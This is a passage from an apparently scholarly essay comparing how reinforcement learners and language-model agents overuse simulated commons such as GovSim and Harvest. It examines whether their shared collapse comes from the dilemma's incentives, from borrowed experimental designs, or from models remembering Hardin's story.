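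*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should run robustness audits before they draw any conclusions from language agents. Its tests include a prisoner's dilemma presented in plain, moralised and risk-focused wordings, with the same payoffs each time. It also compares agents that receive the game's history as a table with agents that receive it as a narrative.

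### What changes the result for a reinforcement learner

Reinforcement learners aren't affected by the experimenter's choice of words, but their results can depend just as heavily on the settings, such as the beam and the walls in the original Harvest described earlier. In *SocialJax*, however, walls hardly affected how much selfish agents collected.

Slower regrowth reduces the supply of apples but does not necessarily make sparing them much more worthwhile. When a lone agent eats one of three neighbouring apples, each empty spot nearby loses future value worth about 0.33 of an apple at the 2017 regrowth rates and about 0.38 at the slower rates in *SocialJax*, assuming the same discount.

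How much the discount matters depends on how the resource grows. In the energy reserve of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a modest increase in the discount was enough to make the selfish households in the calculation drain the supply. A single owner of GovSim's fishery could discount the future far more heavily and still gain by waiting. A ton of fish left in a depleted lake becomes two tons, so waiting is better as long as a month's delay reduces the value of the fish by less than half.

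*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) puts reinforcement learners into a version of that fishery. Each learner observes only the amount of fish per agent and chooses one of eight catches, from 0 to 50 tons. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each combination of stock and catch, discounts future rewards by 10 per cent per month, and trains for a million simulated months. The researchers enlarged the lake in proportion to the number of agents, so the sustainable catch from a full lake is always 10 tons each.

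The researchers varied the group size, the reward and how often the agents acted at random during training. After training, the agents played the usual twelve months without acting at random.

| Agents | Reward for each agent | Random choices in training | Months survived | Tons per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its own catch | 50% | 1.0 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | The group's average catch | 50% | 12.0 | 2 | 0.84 |
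| 5 | The group's average catch | 10% | 12.0 | 113 | 0.70 |
| 200 | Its own catch | 50% | 1.0 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 200 | The group's average catch | 50% | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |
| 200 | The group's average catch | 10% | 1.0 | 20 | 0.74 |

Selfish learners emptied the lake in the first month, as the weaker language models did. The learners had never read a story about fishing, so the rules and their training were enough to produce the collapse. They overfished because they had to share whatever they left, not because they were impatient. A ton left in the lake doubles by the next month, but a selfish agent can expect to catch only a fifth of the two tons. After the discount, that share is worth 0.36 tons, less than the one ton the agent could catch now. For a single owner, the two tons would be worth 1.8 tons after the discount, so waiting would be better.

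The amount of random behaviour probably made matters worse. A random choice among the eight catches averages about 21 tons. If five agents choose at random half the time, these choices alone remove about 53 tons a month from a full lake, more than it can replace. A selfish agent training alongside them has little chance to learn that restraint benefits it. The four selfish learners of Danassis and colleagues did sustain their fishery, so collapse is not inevitable for learners of this general kind.

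The same calculation may explain why five agents with a shared reward caught almost nothing. During training, they had to make up for the random catches by taking as little as possible, and they kept doing so once the random catches stopped. When only 10 per cent of their choices were random, they caught nearly the full sustainable amount, though some agents took much more than others. For 200 agents, however, the lower rate gave a worse result than the higher one. No single rate is therefore neutral for comparing groups of different sizes.

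Bharadwaj and colleagues designed an algorithm, Kant-Q, to build universalization into learning. An agent updates its table only in months when every agent has chosen the same catch. It therefore learns what happens if everyone takes 5 tons, or 10, or 50, but not what it could gain by taking more than the others.

This works only if the agents' choices match often enough. When five agents each choose at random half the time, independently of one another, the chance that they all try a particular catch that none of them currently prefers is about one in a million. These agents learned very little, and their lake lasted 5.4 months on average. The researchers then gave every agent the same sequence of random numbers during training, so they all tried the same catch each month. Agents in groups of 5 and 200 learned to take 10 tons each from a full lake, and every agent caught 120 tons over the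 twelve months.

Universalization therefore helped both kinds of agent in the same fishery. The language agents were told the safe catch in a sentence, whereas the Kant-Q learners found it by trying out shared catch levels. The learners also depend on everyone following the same rule. If one agent always takes the maximum, the others never see a month in which everyone takes less, so they cannot learn that 10 tons would be better. They also have no way to detect or punish the agent responsible.

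## Whether the agreement comes from the dilemma or from the experimenters

Selfish reinforcement learners and many language models from 2024 emptied the same simulated fishery in its first month. The dilemma may have caused both collapses. But Bharadwaj and colleagues took their fishery from GovSim, so the two experiments also shared rules that may have made collapse unusually likely. The language models had also been trained on text about commons, which could have influenced how much they caught.

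### When agreement between models counts as evidence

Levins (1966) described a similar problem in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Every model contains artificial assumptions, so a result may come from those assumptions and not from the biology. He proposed studying one question with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. If they agree, this suggests that the result doesn't depend on the simplifications. To find out how an unpredictable environment affects a species, for example, he used one model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of conditions, and a third that followed two versions of a single gene. In all three, an unpredictable environment favoured populations that can cope with varied conditions.

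Philosophers call this method robustness analysis. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of predators to prey, averaged over time, is

$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m}$$

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, and *b* is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*. If each changes by 10 per cent, the ratio of predators to prey falls by about 18 per cent, so the pesticide leaves relatively more prey. This effect still occurs when modellers limit the number of prey, and again when they limit how fast a predator can eat. The simplest model also predicts that both populations rise and fall in endless regular cycles, but that prediction no longer holds once the number of prey is limited.

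In Weisberg's next step, modellers look for the structure that produces the effect in all the models. They conclude that if a system has this structure, the effect will follow, other things being equal. They then look for changes that stop the structure from producing the effect.

Agreement between models can still mislead. Levins gave the example of two models in which species that breed faster have smaller average populations. The models agreed because, in both, a higher breeding rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody had intended.

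Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, turned this danger into the general objection that models may agree because of something they have in common, and not because of anything in the world. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, add that having many models is no protection if they all share a questionable assumption. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, considers it reasonable to believe several bathroom scales from different makers if they all show 300 pounds, because they are unlikely to share a fault. Ten scales from one faulty production line would be much weaker evidence.

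Requiring complete independence would be too strict, however. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, discusses the botanist Robert Brown, who saw pollen grains jiggling in water and then saw the same motion in powdered minerals. The two experiments were almost identical, but the second ruled out the explanation that the motion came from something alive. On Schupbach's account, a repeated result is useful evidence when a rival explanation would have predicted a different result.

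Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for experiments like Brown's but disputes it for many sets of models. When several models of an epidemic agree, researchers still need a separate reason to think that the models match the real disease. Commons games are experiments if the question is why artificial agents overuse a simulated resource, and models if the question is what will happen to a real fishery or a shared computer service.

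To answer the second question, researchers also need evidence that the same incentives exist outside the game. Willis and colleagues mention a possible case, in which automated programs competing to collect training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting sites and knocked some offline.

### What a spared fish returns

The argument that the dilemma itself explains the agreement has four premises:

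1. Each agent keeps everything it takes, while the whole group bears the loss of future supply.
2. An agent's share of that loss is smaller than its gain.
3. Training, reasoning or imitation pushes agents towards whatever raises their own payoffs.
4. One agent's restraint does not lead the others to hold back.

If all four conditions hold, any kind of agent will tend to take more than the resource can replace. Perolat and colleagues attribute this prediction to economic theory, and add that even an agent clever enough to see the trap cannot escape it by holding back alone.

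GovSim's doubling rule shows how the second premise depends on the size of the group. Suppose one of *n* harvesters leaves a unit that it could have taken. By the next month, the unit has become two. If the group then harvests the whole stock and splits it equally, the agent that held back receives

$$\frac{2}{n}$$

units in return. With five harvesters, it has given up 1 unit for 0.4. A single harvester gives up 1 unit for 2, and each of two harvesters would break even. If the stock multiplied by *g* instead of doubling, the return would be *g*/*n*, so restraint would pay only if *g* were larger than the number of harvesters.

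The return improves if the whole group leaves the unit to grow for longer. After *k* months it has become 2ᵏ units, and each harvester's share is 2ᵏ/*n*.

| Harvesters | Return after one month on 1 unit left | Months the group must wait for a return above 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 7 |

The calculation assumes that agents care only about their own harvest, that they value later units as much as present ones, and that the stock stays between its upper and lower limits. If a GovSim lake has 50 tons left after the month's catch, leaving one more ton adds nothing to the next month's stock, which cannot exceed 100. But near the point of collapse, one more ton could save every later catch.

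The most important assumption is that the group splits the whole stock equally. Suppose instead that four of the five agents always take 10 tons each, and that the lake starts full. If the fifth agent takes 11, 49 tons remain and double to 98. For the lake to refill by the following month, 50 tons must stay in it, so after the other four take their 40, the fifth agent can take only 8 instead of its usual 10. It has gained 1 ton and lost 2, as it would if it owned the lake. When the others stick to fixed catches, an agent receives the full return on what it leaves, so the second premise fails.

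The fifth agent could also empty the lake at once, but it would get only 60 tons, compared with 120 from taking 10 tons a month for a year. A selfish agent should therefore hold back if it expects the others to keep to 10 tons, and take as much as it can if it expects them to take everything. *SocialJax* found a similar pattern on its open Harvest map, where cooperating paid off for an agent only if all the others cooperated. In games like these, whether the commons collapses depends on what agents expect of one another as well as on the payoffs, which may be why discussion reduced overuse in GovSim.

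Groups of 4 sustained a common resource much better than groups of 64 did in two experiments with different games and no authors in common. Danassis and colleagues trained reinforcement learners in a fishery, and Willis and colleagues tested programs written by language models on a common-pool resource with different growth rules. This similar response to group size is the strongest evidence that the shared dilemma matters.

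The simple arithmetic predicts the direction of this effect but not the level of cooperation. In the resource that Willis and colleagues used, a unit left in a badly depleted stock grows to almost three. Split equally, that returns at most 0.75 units to each player in a group of 4 and 0.05 in a group of 64. Both returns are less than the unit given up, so restraint should lose in both cases. Yet it lasted in the small groups, where random grouping sometimes put cooperative programs together.

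Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the incentives more directly. Their five learners stopped emptying the lake once each was rewarded with the group's average catch instead of its own. Under that reward, a ton caught now gives each learner 0.2 tons, but if it is left to double and caught later, it gives each learner 0.4 tons. The fishery and the number of agents were the same, so the shared rules cannot explain the difference.

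### Borrowed games, measures and authors

Researchers may instead have got similar results because they built similar experiments. Piatti and colleagues say they follow Perolat and colleagues in measuring a group in several ways, and the two papers use the same formula for equality. GovSim replaces the average time of harvest with the number of months the resource survives. It also expresses efficiency as a share of the largest sustainable catch, 600 tons over a year. GPT-4o agents averaged 66 tons each across the three stories, so a group of five scored 55 per cent.

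Using the same measure in both literatures does not cause a commons to collapse, but it can make different outcomes look alike. Llama-3-70B groups lost the resource in the first month of every run and still scored 91 per cent for equality, close to GPT-4o's 94 per cent. If both literatures reported similar equality, that would therefore be weak evidence that their agents behaved similarly.

Several authors have also worked on both reinforcement learners and language agents. Joel Leibo co-wrote the 2017 papers that introduced Harvest and defined sequential social dilemmas, as well as the 2026 papers by Willis and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. Zhijing Jin is an author of three of the main studies of language agents: GovSim, the token game with sanctions, and *CoopEval*. However, the original Harvest and GovSim papers share no authors, so the first well-known collapse among language agents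 came from a separate team.

The reuse of games matters more than the overlap in authors. Wu and Silva, Mosquera and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all used versions of Harvest. Curvo, Rehm, Yuan and Bharadwaj, with their colleagues, all used versions of GovSim. GovSim's own three scenarios have identical arithmetic, so they count as one design. Together, these studies are closer to tests of two designs than to tests of many independent ones.

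Both groups also drew on research on people. Perolat and colleagues modelled Harvest on experiments in which people moved around a screen collecting a resource. They report that participants in one of these experiments often cooperated by dividing the resource into territories. The only learner with a beam in Harvest later held a territory too. Agents in GovSim could not do this because the lake has no map, so the design determines which solutions can appear. Willis and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment for their public-goods game and economic models of fisheries for their commons. They chose 20 rounds partly to match earlier work.

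Researchers also choose games because they are dilemmas. Guo and colleagues checked that their two games met the formal conditions for a social dilemma. Reinforcement learners are likely to fail in a game that passes this check, because their training follows the same rewards that the check compares. The same inference does not hold for language agents. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, contributed almost its whole endowment in a public-goods game where giving always lowered its own payoff.

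Houkes and colleagues describe a related problem, in which modellers accept a new method only if it reproduces a known result. The method then cannot independently support that result. The same would be true if researchers adjusted a new commons game until selfish agents failed at it.

Failures may also be easier to publish than successes, because there is less to explain when agents share a lake without trouble. This is only a conjecture, and successes are published too, as Rehm's results show.

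### What language models may remember

A language model might recognise the situation and either act out Hardin's story by overusing the resource or apply its lesson and hold back. Reinforcement learners are not trained on text, so familiarity with the story cannot explain why they fail. But the two kinds of agent could still reach the same outcome for different reasons, the learners because of their rewards and the language agents because they are reproducing a familiar story.

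Hardin's example was a pasture, so GovSim's pasture should be the scenario that models recognise most easily. But GPT-4-turbo always depleted the pasture and always sustained the fishery, while Claude 3 Opus did slightly better with the pasture than with the fishery. Memory of Hardin's story could explain GPT-4-turbo's overgrazing and Claude 3 Opus's restraint equally well, so neither result gives that explanation much support unless researchers say in advance which one it predicts.

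Newer models may have been trained on GovSim's code, prompts and results, which Piatti and colleagues published. This could account for some of the improvement since 2024. However, the GPT-5.4 Mini agents in Rehm's fishery averaged 7 tons, the amount they needed to survive, rather than the 10 tons that are safe in GovSim, so they were using the new instructions and not just repeating a number from training.

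The hidden rules in the games of Guo and colleagues are another partial test. No model could have read beforehand which tools would work in a given episode, yet the agents still overharvested and free-rode. In their notes, they also gave reasons based on what their rivals had just done. But the models could still have recognised the dilemma, because the prompt included the central rule of Harvest, that apples grow back only near other apples.

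Language models may also remember something more general, such as the idea that contributing is good. Willis and colleagues tested this indirectly with a collective-risk game, in which each player keeps or contributes one unit and everyone receives two if at least half contribute. Any contribution beyond half is wasted. The researchers ran every program against all possible seven-round histories of three opponents.

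| Model that wrote the programs | Contributions by programs with a collective attitude | Contributions by programs with a selfish attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 70% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 91% | 24% |

Programs with a collective attitude contributed more than the group needed. This may reflect a general belief in cooperation, but it could also be because the prompts asked for altruistic or prosocial behaviour, or because extra contributions protect a group that cannot talk from falling just short.

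However, the models wrote different programs for different games. In the public-goods game, few programs contributed when their opponents were defecting. In the commons game, the programs seemed to respond mainly to how much of the resource remained. Both patterns suggest that the models took some account of the rules.

A clearer test would use a game in which the familiar lesson of restraint is wrong. If a lake refills to 100 tons of fish every month no matter how much the agents catch, restraint wastes fish. A model that holds back anyway is probably relying on memory, while one that takes its share of the whole lake is following the rules. Researchers could repeat the test with an invented resource and unfamiliar words to see whether the fishing story affects the models' choices.

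### Where the results differ

If copied designs explain the agreement, experiments with similar designs should produce similar results, so differences between them are a good test of that explanation. Groups in Rehm's fishery survived far more often than the 2024 groups, although the lake was the same. The minimum catch may have helped them, but even with it, Claude Haiku 4.5 groups always failed, while groups running on three other models always lasted. Since all four models played the same game, the design cannot account for the differences between them.

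Skill had opposite effects in Harvest and GovSim, which is a problem for the simplest version of the shared-dilemma explanation. Skilled harvesting ruined the commons in Harvest, but in GovSim groups of more capable models survived longer. Llama-3-8B groups survived for an average of one month across the three stories, and GPT-4o groups for 9.3 months.

The best reply is that the two experiments measured different skills. A learner that finds apples faster puts more pressure on the supply, while a language agent that can look ahead may see that a year of restraint is worth more than one large catch. This reply saves the explanation but weakens it, because the dilemma no longer predicts collapse by itself. Researchers also need to know what the agents can foresee and what they expect of one another.

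The shared dilemma better explains the effects of unequal power, which protected the armed learner's territory in Harvest but ruined most of the pools in Borah's experiment. By the fishery calculation, the learner's return on an apple it left unpicked was close to a sole owner's, while a king had to share its return with three others. Memory does not obviously explain this difference. But the incentives do not explain the GPT-4o kings that preserved the pool.

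The beam is a less decisive case. Neither the language agents in OpenHarvest nor most later groups of selfish reinforcement learners repeated the recovery of 2017, so the OpenHarvest result is weak evidence that the kind of agent matters more than the design. The recovery may have depended on details of the original game, which would support the design explanation.

To settle the question, researchers would have to put reinforcement learners and language agents in the same game, with the same map, beam and number of rivals, and give each enough time to learn. They could then increase the number of harvesters from one and see whether both kinds of agent stop showing restraint at the same number. OpenHarvest would suit this experiment because its hidden rules also limit the role of memory, but Guo and colleagues describe training learners that can adapt to those rules as an open challenge.
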